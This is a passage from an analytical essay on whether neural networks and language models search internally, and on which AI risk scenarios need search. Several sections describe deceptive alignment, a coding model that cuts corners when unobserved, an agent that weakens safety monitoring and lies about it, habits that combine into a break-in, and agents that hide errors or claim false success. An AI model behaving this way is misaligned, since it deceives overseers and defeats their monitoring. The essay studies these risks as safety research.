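Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the one after the move Leela chose. As in the CoinRun experiment, the part of the network that evaluates positions wasn't controlling what the network did.

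### Between heuristics and a general search

Here is how much of a search researchers have found in each system:

| Network | Represented goal | Prediction of consequences | Comparison of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC | Partly: some channels mark the targets, and paths grow back from them | Yes: kernels encode where a push moves a box | Yes, between pieces of paths |
| Searchless chess transformer | Not tested inside | Predicts the chance of winning, but nobody has looked for future moves | Yes, but outside the network and one move deep |
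| Leela's move-choosing network | Not shown | Yes, in many tactical puzzles | Some evidence, from positions with two good lines |

These results are hard to explain if trained networks contain only heuristics. The Sokoban network builds routes, abandons those that hit walls and lets the remaining ones compete. It does this with simple local rules that would each look like a heuristic on their own but together amount to a search.

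But neither the Sokoban network nor Leela looks like a general search with a separate objective that developers could replace. The Sokoban network can handle targets in new places because its input includes their positions. Giving it a different kind of goal, such as keeping every box away from the targets, would probably mean changing the kernels that start, extend and stop its paths. This is close to what Shah expected of a system that is itself a search. In Leela, different components handle different kinds of position, and a preference for safety can override the result, so replacing the goal of its look-ahead, if someone could find that goal, wouldn't necessarily change the move.

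The networks also fit some of the earlier arguments about architecture. The Sokoban network is recurrent, and it reuses its search as Vendrov had accepted such a network might, repeatedly applying the same kernels to every box at every square. Leela, a transformer, seems to have the duplicated machinery that Kees and janus described. It has at least 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly through its 15 layers. But nobody has shown that these heads are copies of one procedure.

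The results are weaker evidence of how often training produces search. Sokoban levels are randomly generated and hard to solve with short-sighted moves, and the Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, which makes it easy to extend paths across it. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and warned that chess might favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Even Vendrov expected search in problems of this kind, such as random mazes.

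## Do language models search internally?

Ordinary prose is a better test than chess or Sokoban of whether training favours search, because a language model can predict most words from the preceding ones using learned patterns, without search.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The model could therefore search by comparing options in its hidden activations, or by writing the options out and comparing them in the text.

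### What "internally" covers

Suppose someone asks a model for the cheapest way from Paris to Rome. Before answering, it writes down a train, a bus and a flight, estimates the price of each, and picks the bus. This is a search, because the text contains candidates, a criterion and a comparison. Whether it is an internal search, as the 2019 definition requires, depends on what counts as the system. The search is internal if the system includes the text the model writes and reads back, but external if the system is only the network during one forward pass.

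The second reading seems better for a model that always reasons in writing before it acts, because the whole loop produces its behaviour. But such a model resembles Shah's system that calls a search, since the user supplied the objective and could have asked for the fastest route instead. The network generates and rates the options in forward passes that may or may not contain search.

Writing out its reasoning also lets a model compute in many more sequential steps. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, so a single pass through it has 64 sequential steps. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can use up to 64,000 steps before it answers.

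The written comparison may have no effect on the answer, because the activations may have already determined it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a conflict in the research on this point. Some studies find signs of a plan before the written reasoning begins, which suggests that the text might just repeat it. Other considerations make it unlikely that a model could work out the whole path in advance. To settle this, researchers need to know how much planning a model can do in its activations.

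### Planning to say "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for plans that never appear in the text. They say a model engages in latent planning if its internal representation of a future word or concept has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word after at least one other token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit, which they call backward planning.

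The second condition excludes many cases. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would have written the next word, "is", whatever the capital was. The definition also excludes cases where a future word is merely predictable. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read several future numbers from its activations, though counting in twos takes no planning.

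In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes got "an" right, and only the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

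The researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into features. Most features are inactive on any given input, and each one ideally responds to a single concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. The edits had little effect on prompts where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and requires no planning.

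Another test makes it less plausible that the model just stores "an accountant" as one long word. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1, and it is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog" as a unit. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result when choosing the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

### Rhyming couplets

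In these tests the plan reaches only two words ahead. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a longer plan in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the final word and shaped the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line. The way it began the second line depended little on how the line would end. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

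The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each altered line. The rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. They found a few features for particular words, such as one for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". Amplifying such features in simple stories sometimes made a model write a whole phrase that suited the word, and larger models did so more often. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

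So planning grows with scale, but Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with the tasks that are common in training, rather than the single reusable search that Wentworth expected. They also suggest why pre-training might not encourage planning more strongly. In pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then continues from the real token. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it continues from "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may gain more from planning.

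Ma and Rui (2026) also studied couplets in *Where's the Plan?*, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the second line begins. The probes worked better on larger models, and in the largest model of each family they worked clearly better at the line break than one token later. The probe results alone would suggest that all three families plan their rhymes in advance.

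Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations at the line break with those from the same line ending in "fear". A model that relied on the line break would now rhyme with "fear". Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, did this up to 63% of the time, and no other model clearly did it. In the other models, replacing the activations at the word "fright" itself changed the rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to look back at the first line's last word when producing a rhyme, and not to use the copy at the line break.

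In Gemma, five attention heads carried nearly all of the usable rhyme information to the line break. The 63% is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its plausible range is 48% to 78%. The difference between Gemma and the other models is much larger than that uncertainty. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma.

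### A planned word and a choice between words

None of this is search in the narrow sense. The "accountant" features work like the step rule's stored target in the earlier grid example, because changing them changes what the model works towards. Backward planning adds some knowledge of what has to come before the target. But a model can have both the target and this knowledge without comparing possible endings. "Carrot" suggests rabbits, "grab it" suggests words that sound like "rabbit", and the two associations could combine to make "rabbit" the target. The model would then write towards "rabbit" without having chosen it from a set of candidates.

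Every language model scores all possible tokens at the end of each pass and usually picks one with a high score, but this is not a search, and neither is the last step of Barnett's key-seeking network.

A better test for search would use a couplet whose second line could end well in either "rabbit" or "habit". Researchers would need to find both words represented before the model begins that line, along with a rating of each based on how good a line it would allow. Changing the earlier text so that a rabbit made no sense should lower the rating for "rabbit". Artificially raising that rating should then make the model write towards "rabbit" again.

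Suppressing "rabbit" and seeing the model write "habit" instead wouldn't be enough to show that the model compared the two words. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others even without a comparison. The Sokoban researchers got around this problem by cutting the connections through which competing routes suppress each other. Neither Hanna and Ameisen nor Ma and Rui ran a test like that on a language model.

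### How many steps fit in one pass?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan without writing anything down. Their task uses a graph with several branches of equal length leading out from one point, S. Suppose the branches are A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I. The model gets the list of links and a target, F, and has to name the first step, D. All the branches look alike from S, so the model can only guess unless it follows the links between S and the target.

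The researchers trained a tiny transformer from scratch and also tested Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B), Qwen3 (8B and 32B), GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They fine-tuned the Qwen models and GPT-4o, but OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4. For that model, they put worked examples in the prompt and switched off written reasoning.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branches it could handle |
|---|---|---|
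| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

A model counted as handling a given number of steps if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4 may often be wrong at seven steps.

The limit seems to come more from what training can find than from what a network can do. No model that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six-step problems did better than guessing, but a strategy learned on problems of five steps or fewer still beat chance on problems of up to eight. Hubinger and colleagues raised this reachability problem in 2019. A method that follows only four of six links is right no more often than a guess, so training does not reinforce the partial progress. Other researchers had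 already trained small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy problems with hard ones. Real training data also contains many easy problems, so it is doubtful that the limit is this low for tasks that come in every size.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each link, the models solved graphs with branches of 20 steps, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates. At that depth, the text can't just restate an answer the model already had, at least for models that fail at six steps without writing out the links.

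The small transformer learned to concentrate its attention on the links between the target and S, in backward order. From F the only link back is to E, and from E the only one is to D, so a program that works this way never has alternatives to compare. It plans several steps ahead, but its method is closer to solving equations by elimination than to searching a tree. The larger models may do the same. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B named a later point on the correct branch, as if it had traced back from the target and stopped too soon.

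Xu and colleagues suggest one exception. When there were only two branches, the small transformer split its attention about evenly between them. It may have followed one branch and chosen the other if the first didn't reach the target, which would be about the smallest search possible.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while earlier models managed six-minute problems at most. Minutes of student time don't convert into steps of look-ahead, since a model might recognize a problem that a student has to work through. Still, the findings are a reason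 not to assume that seven steps is the limit for the stronger models released since.

Astra may also have a different architecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which usually means running the text through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the report is right, the model could reuse the same mechanism within a single pass, which would remove Vendrov's objection to expecting a reusable search in transformers.

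### A maze with a useless key

Most language models that act as agents reason in writing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves through mazes towards a goal square. The model sees the whole maze as text and reasons in writing before choosing a move.

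The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. It typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their actual positions, but missed many walls. After the reasoning, it identified only 60% of the squares correctly.

A second probe was trained to decode the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For exact sequences of five moves, it was most accurate before the reasoning, at 7.3%. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because an agent in a maze often repeats its last move. One interpretation is that the model starts with a rough map and a vague route, and the written reasoning turns them into a definite next move.

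The maps also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the maze had looked the way the probe reconstructed it. A goal-directed agent with a faulty map would make such mistakes, but part of this agreement is probably luck, because a wrong move will quite often be right for some other position of the goal. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations in a single layer at the places where the probes read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the move. The decoded map could therefore be present but unused, like the rhyme at Llama's line break.

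The behavioural tests are easier to interpret. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and about 99% of its moves were the best available. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

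The model was almost perfect at fetching a key to open a door, which is a step towards another goal. It sometimes also fetched a key when there was no door, which looks more like a habit set off by a cue. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the task in the prompt doesn't always override this. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent was similarly drawn to keys, but that attraction dominated its behaviour, whereas this model usually still pursues the goal it was given.

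The test resembles outcome devaluation because the missing door makes the key worthless. As with the rats, a failure can have more than one cause. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model may sometimes have believed that it needed the key, in which case it was planning competently from a false belief. Unlike a rat, which can't explain why it pressed the lever, GPT-OSS-20B writes several lines before it moves, so someone could check the 17% of runs to see whether it argued for fetching the key or never mentioned it.

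## Which threats depend on internal search?

Whether a model acts out of habit or because it planned to would matter a great deal if it were switching off an alarm, though it hardly matters when the model is fetching a useless key in a maze. A model that planned to switch off the alarm might go on to hide what it had done, while one acting out of habit might stop there. Developers would need different tools to prevent each behavior.

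People who worry about misaligned AI have several kinds of failure in mind, and some need more of the machinery of search than others. This table covers four of them, using the three ingredients from the earlier comparison of grid programs:

| Threat | Represented goal | Prediction of consequences | Comparison of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuit of a wrong goal | No | No | No |
| Deceptive alignment | Yes | Yes | Useful, but a formula could replace it |
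| New strategies that training never rewarded | Yes, at least for the length of the task | Yes, unless the system can afford to experiment | Probably, for hard problems |
| Harm built up from many learned habits | No | No | No |

### One wrong goal, in one place or everywhere

The lunar lander steers into a red crater without any of the three ingredients. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer should cover systems like it. He used "mesa-controller" for any trained policy that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by search, by thermostat-like feedback or by memorizing what works. He wrote that if a policy that searches and one that doesn't are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. Even if controllers turn out to be less dangerous, and so easier to guard against, the definition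 should still include them.

Richard Ngo objected that this covers every highly competent policy. Demski then excluded "totally myopic" policies, such as a system that answers each question without steering towards anything beyond its answer, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia.

It is less obvious how a controller would become severely misaligned, because it is unclear why a network would memorize good ways of pursuing an objective that nobody trained it on. Demski replied that a realistic controller would compress what it had learned into simpler strategies rather than act as a lookup table, and that those strategies might generalize in the wrong direction.

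But he conceded that a represented goal makes a difference. Without one, a system that learns one bad behaviour is not much more likely to learn another that serves the same end. Suppose the lander's operators also let it choose where to refuel. Its three rules about red ground don't affect that choice, but a planner that valued red ground would pick the depot from which it could reach the most craters. A planner with the wrong goal is likely to go wrong in every choice that affects the goal, while a controller can be badly wrong about one kind of choice without being wrong about others.

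### What deceptive alignment requires

Deceptive alignment is more closely tied to search. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term for a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training because it has some other objective and expects good behaviour to serve it. They gave three conditions:

1. The model's objective must extend across updates to its parameters, so that it matters to the model what later versions of itself do. (Some other way of gaining more by misbehaving later would also be enough.)
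2. The model must know that training is selecting it for a base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
3. The model must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something the model does.

In one example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can modify the robot only during the first two of five runs. If it makes a wrong move in either of those, training replaces its objective with the base objective. The robot has all this information. If it goes to B in the first run, it will go to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and then to B in the rest, it reaches B three times.

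The robot has a reason to wait only if all the conditions hold. A robot that cares only about the current run goes to B at once. So does a robot that doesn't know about the modification, because it expects to reach B five times. A robot that thinks training will never end gains nothing by waiting, so it might as well go to B now.

The third condition concerns what the model expects, so a model could also be deceptively aligned because it wrongly believes that it will get a chance to misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a model might learn about its own training by reading about it. For example, an agent that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI methods and work out its own situation from it.

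They also argued that deception could persist through training. A model that pursues both its own objective and the training objective will make some mistakes, which training will keep correcting. Once the model focuses entirely on looking good in training, its own objective has almost no effect on its behavior there, so training does little to change that objective, an effect they called crystallization.

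This threat needs a represented goal and predictions, since the robot has to know where B is and what would happen if it went there too soon. The robot doesn't have to compare three visits with one itself, because someone could do that comparison in advance. If m runs remain after training, waiting gets the robot to B m times and going early gets it there once. A program could therefore store the rule "go to A during training if m is more than one" and apply it to any value of m without comparing plans.

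Demski argued more generally in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a strategy that doesn't search can still keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world, and combine the two by calculation. Training can then raise the model's score by improving what it knows about the world, including what its trainers want, without correcting its goal. He considered this a critical ingredient of deception.

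That goes further than *Selection vs Control*, where he had ruled out "explicitly planned treacherous turns" by systems without search. (In a treacherous turn, a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour.) He added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to say such things with confidence. The earlier statement seems right for the plants in his ranking of agent-like things, since plants have no separate goal or world model. It is less convincing for a far more capable system of the same kind as the guided missile, which has both.

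### Could a habit do the same job?

A model might also learn to behave well only when someone is watching, without reasoning about why. Suppose a developer trains a coding model, and in half of the training episodes the prompt mentions that a person will review the code. Honest work earns 0.8 points in every episode. A shortcut earns 1 point if nobody reviews it and 0 if somebody does. A model that always works honestly averages 0.8, and one that always takes the shortcut averages 0.5. A model that takes the shortcut only when the prompt doesn't mention a reviewer averages 0.9, so training favours it.

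This model would do well in any test that was obviously a test, and then cut corners after release. That could be as bad for its users as deceptive alignment. But the model needs only a rule that connects a cue to a behaviour, and this rule differs from a deceptive plan in where it comes from and what it can do.

The model could learn this rule only if training rewarded the shortcut. The robot on the grid never goes to B in training, and no reward teaches it to go there later. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a model would be unlikely to discover by exploration that the threat of modification can disappear. It would have to infer this by abstract reasoning or consider it possible from the start.

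The coding model is also easy to catch. If a reviewer checks its work and the prompt doesn't mention the check, the reviewer will see it take the shortcut, and a penalty will start to weaken the rule. A deceptive planner could suspect an unannounced check. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned that such a model could remove the threat of modification itself, for instance by exploiting vulnerabilities in the software it runs on or by manipulating its programmers. The coding model's rule gives it no reason to do that.

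A habit can be just as hard to train away as a deceptive plan if its cue never appears in training. In the policy gradient example with the mouse, reward did not change the cheese computation when it was inactive. A rule that stays inactive throughout training survives for the same reason, even if the model does nothing to protect it.

Demski considered how such rules might arise without anyone training them. The argument draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains small subnetworks that training will pick out and strengthen. Demski imagined a saboteur who, given any training process, designs a second one that produces the same behaviour on all the original examples but harmful behaviour on a few others. Researchers who study data poisoning do much the same thing. If the subnetwork the saboteur needs is there from the start, it is also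 there during the original training, and nothing in that training selects against it.

Demski devised this as an argument against one version of the hypothesis, because he found the conclusion "pretty silly", but he became less sure. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* replied that a small amount of deceptiveness shouldn't last, because deception helps only someone who is already fairly good at it. The commenter gave the example of friends who were such bad liars that it wasn't worth trying to lie.

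That reply is good for a model that has to actively deceive its trainers, but it doesn't work for a dormant rule, which needs no skill until something triggers it. The bigger weakness in Demski's argument is that it shows only that harmful rules could be present. A network could contain an enormous number of dormant rules, most of which would do something useless if triggered, and the argument gives no reason to expect competent, harmful ones.

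Some of the disagreement comes from the term "treacherous turn". *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses it for any case where a model performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. By that definition, the lander makes a treacherous turn when it reaches a site with a red crater, so a treacherous turn doesn't require search. The broad definition is reasonable for someone who wants to prevent every form of the harm, but it is less useful for choosing a defence, because an unannounced inspection works much better against the coding model than against the robot.

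### Strategies that nobody rewarded

Hubinger and colleagues contrasted plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, with people, who do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. They attributed the difference to the optimization that brains perform. They worried that an AI with the same ability might take extreme actions far outside what its developers intended.

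In the story of the coding system that steals money to bribe people to click "merge", the system has to predict that hacking leads to money, money to bribes and bribes to clicks, although it has never experienced any of these steps. It also needs a criterion for success, even if only for this task. It may not need to compare possible plans, since a formula could in principle produce the plan directly, but nobody knows of such a formula for problems like robbing a bank. Demski noted in *Selection vs Control* that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

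New strategies can also arise without prediction. Wings, for example, evolved through variation and natural selection. Something similar could happen if a company ran ten thousand copies of an agent, each acting slightly differently, and retrained the agent on whatever scored well. Over many rounds, the agent might acquire a strategy that no copy had worked out in advance. The search would take place in the company's training process, not inside the network. This works only where failure has minor consequences. A failed bank robbery tends to alert people who can prevent another attempt, so a strategy like that has to succeed more or less the first time.

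Habits can also combine in new ways. Demski expected that controllers would tend to learn harmful instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour useful for many different goals, because effective strategies often include it. For example, an agent might have three habits that have each often helped it finish a task. It looks for a password when it lacks access to a file, retries failed commands with broader permissions, and shuts down programs that block it. On an unfamiliar computer network, each habit could set up the conditions for the next, and the result would look very much like a planned break-in.

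A system made of habits would behave differently from a planner when something went wrong. It would stop at the first obstacle that didn't trigger any of its habits, whereas a planner could look for a way around it. So people defending a network should have a better chance of stopping a system made of habits, because they only have to do something it hasn't met before.

### One hour of planning a day

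A system can be dangerous without planning all the time. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* made this point with a story about an architect designing a prison for three people.

Alice is obsessed with escaping from prison. She eats, sleeps, works and makes friends only when it helps her get out. Carol isn't trying to escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour on escaping. For about half of that hour, he watches the guards and explores at odd moments during the day. For the other half, he thinks hard in his cell before he goes to sleep.

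A psychologist would say that Bob resembles Carol, since they do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time. The architect should group him with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, and each one works 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail at once is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

so the prison holds Carol with 99.999% certainty. That calculation is useless for Alice and Bob, because they will arrange for all five layers to fail together. Alice will find a plan sooner, but the difference is one of degree. If a good plan takes 480 hours of work and Alice puts in 16 hours a day, she will have it in a month. Bob will have it in 16 months.

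The commenter concluded that people should ask whether explicit optimization for a wrong goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Barnett's point that people mostly act on heuristics. But a part-time planner is nearly as dangerous as a full-time one only if its goal and partial plans persist between sessions. Bob's hour of planning is valuable to him only because he remembers the plan and sticks to it for the other 23. An AI system that planned an escape in one conversation and kept no record of it would have to start again in the next.

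Carol also deserves more attention than the story gives her. If a prison held a hundred thousand Carols and each had one chance to escape, it should expect one of them to get out. Companies run far more copies of AI models than that, and the copies aren't independent, since a cue that triggers a bad habit in one will trigger it in all the others.

Joe Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness helps to describe people like Bob. A cleanly goal-directed system has a goal, a world model and a general way of finding plans, all separate enough that one could replace the goal without changing the rest. In a messy system, the goal is spread across many entangled heuristics and partial plans. Bob is messy and still dangerous, so scheming doesn't require clean goal-directedness.

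However, messiness weakens some of the arguments that training will produce schemers. Gradient descent could plausibly give a clean system a new goal, and all of the system's planning ability, including any ability to deceive, would then serve that goal. In a messy system, skill at planning a software project may be specific to software projects, so training would have to build much of the machinery for scheming separately.

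### When habits add up

The remaining threat does not require a planner. Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI agents, and each agent has small bad habits that training failed to remove. One hides error messages, another rounds estimates favourably, and another marks nearly finished tasks as finished. None of these habits would do much harm alone, but together they could mislead the company's managers about everything it does.

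The harm that many habits do together depends on whether they push in the same direction. If a hundred habits each push an outcome up or down by one unit at random, the typical net effect is about ten units, the square root of a hundred, compared with a hundred units if they all push the same way. Training can line up habits even in a system without a goal, although Demski's argument about represented goals suggests that such a system's habits should mostly push at random, since nothing in the system lines them up. For example, if all the agents earned their rewards by pleasing human raters, then hiding errors, giving flattering estimates and claiming success too early would all have been rewarded for the same reason. The agents would then appear to share the goal of pleasing people, even though none of them represented it.

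Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure how consistent AI failures are in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Their approach is to give a model the same problem many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer y to a problem whose right answer is t,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - t)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[y] - t\right)^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

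Incoherence here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 10 and a model that answers 10 or −10 with equal probability both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error comes entirely from bias, and the second's entirely from variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Model size had no consistent effect; larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were less coherent on hard ones. When the researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error) as the transformers grew. They suggested that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of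 a wrong goal.

This fits the picture of systems made largely of habits, but it is weak evidence about planners. Incoherence is a proportion of total error, so it can rise while both systematic and unsystematic error fall. If a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 and its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, its systematic error falls from 50 to 2. A system can also vary in what it does without varying in what it achieves. For example, a chess program that chose at random among winning moves would play differently from game to game but still win. Most of the errors in the study were ordinary mistakes on tasks such as science questions and programming. A model whose mistakes on such tasks are usually unpredictable could still pursue a consistent aim in the rare cases where it has one.

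### An incident with several explanations

A single incident can be just as hard to classify. Suppose a company gives an AI agent routine work and later finds that the agent weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing it. When asked about this, the agent falsely denies it.

Habits could explain this behavior. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that has learned to clear obstacles might treat monitoring software as one. Its denial could come from a habit of reporting that everything went as instructed. Or the agent might have predicted that the monitoring would interfere with its task and decided to weaken it, which would be planning toward the goal its user gave it. A deceptively aligned agent would do the same for a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues feared that such a model would remove oversight, but that doesn't make this behavior evidence of deceptive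 alignment when simpler processes could produce it.

To narrow this down, researchers could put copies of an agent in a similar situation where the monitoring plainly doesn't interfere with the task. An agent that only wanted to finish would leave the monitoring alone. If the agent still weakened it, researchers could replace the monitoring with an unfamiliar kind and explain in the instructions what it does. A habit tied to the look of the old software should disappear, while an agent that wanted to avoid oversight would have the same reason to weaken the monitoring. These tests wouldn't be conclusive, since a planner that suspected it was being tested could behave well.

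### Remedies that assume a search

Shah agreed with the prisoner story's author that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The argument requires only that a system's abilities carry over to new situations when its behavioural objective doesn't. But he thought the definition still mattered, because remedies often depend on it. Someone working from the 2019 definition might try to build tools that find the mesa-objective in a network's weights, so that developers can check it. Shah didn't think this would work for a system like Bob.

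Bob's timetable shows why. A tool that looked for a single objective behind all his behaviour would either find nothing or report that he likes reading. In Carol, there may be nothing to find except a readiness to walk through open doors. Retargeting a search has the same problem, because it requires a search with a target.

A more modest tool would look for any planning towards a harmful end, even if that planning explained little of the system's behaviour. It would catch Bob if someone used it during the right hour. A monitor could instead ignore objectives and look for worrying content, such as activations that represent switching off a log. This doesn't require knowing whether a plan or a habit produced the activations, so it could help with either. But it also can't distinguish a model that is about to switch off the log from one that is reading about logs.

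It would be good news in one respect if the most dangerous systems turned out to search, because researchers could look for a represented goal, whereas they would have to find the habits of a system that doesn't search one at a time. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* who expected the most dangerous systems to search, at least to the extent that people do, pointed out that developers might then be able to separate a model into parts, either by designing it that way or by using interpretability tools.

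Limiting computation is also biased towards catching planners. A scheming model has to work out which actions would serve its goal, check whether anyone would notice, and keep its cover stories consistent, which takes computing time that an honest model could spend on its task. A penalty on computing time therefore discourages scheming. It does nothing about the coding model that takes shortcuts whenever the prompt doesn't mention a reviewer, because applying that rule takes very little computation. It also wouldn't remove other controllers that work without search, and a developer who then found no search in the network might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

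Hubinger and colleagues also suggested limiting what a model can learn about its base objective, which would target the second condition for deceptive alignment. They doubted this was practical, because many advanced systems will have to work where that information is easy to find, and a model might also deduce it from the kinds of task it receives. Hiding information could help against a habit for a different reason. If the prompt never reveals whether a reviewer is present, in training or afterwards, the coding model has no cue to learn from. If half of the episodes were reviewed, shortcuts would average 0.5 points and honest work 0.8, so training would favour honest work.

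Behavioural measures of goal-directedness don't require knowing how a system produces its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues describe two of them. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring a system's goal-directedness by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it maximizes some utility function. A step rule that always moves towards its target would score highly on this measure, which is the right result if the aim is to find every system that steers towards a target.

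The other measure, from Everitt and colleagues in 2025, takes a system's abilities into account. Suppose two agents each solve 40% of a set of mazes, but simpler tests show that the first has the skills to solve only 40% and the second has the skills to solve 90%. The first agent counts as more goal-directed because it is using all of its skill. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably different from performance, and fairly consistent across tasks. Without a correction for ability, a difficult task makes an agent look aimless. When Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes, it chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and the walls got denser, but that is no reason to think it was less goal-directed in the harder mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

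Both measures still require inferring a goal from actions, and Arghal and colleagues list several known obstacles to this. Rajcic and Søgaard argued in 2025 that such methods work poorly when goals are vague or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. Also in 2025, Bellot and colleagues proved limits on what an observer can learn about an agent's goals if the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong or if conditions change. For example, an agent that walks away from an exit might not want to leave, or it might believe the exit is somewhere else.

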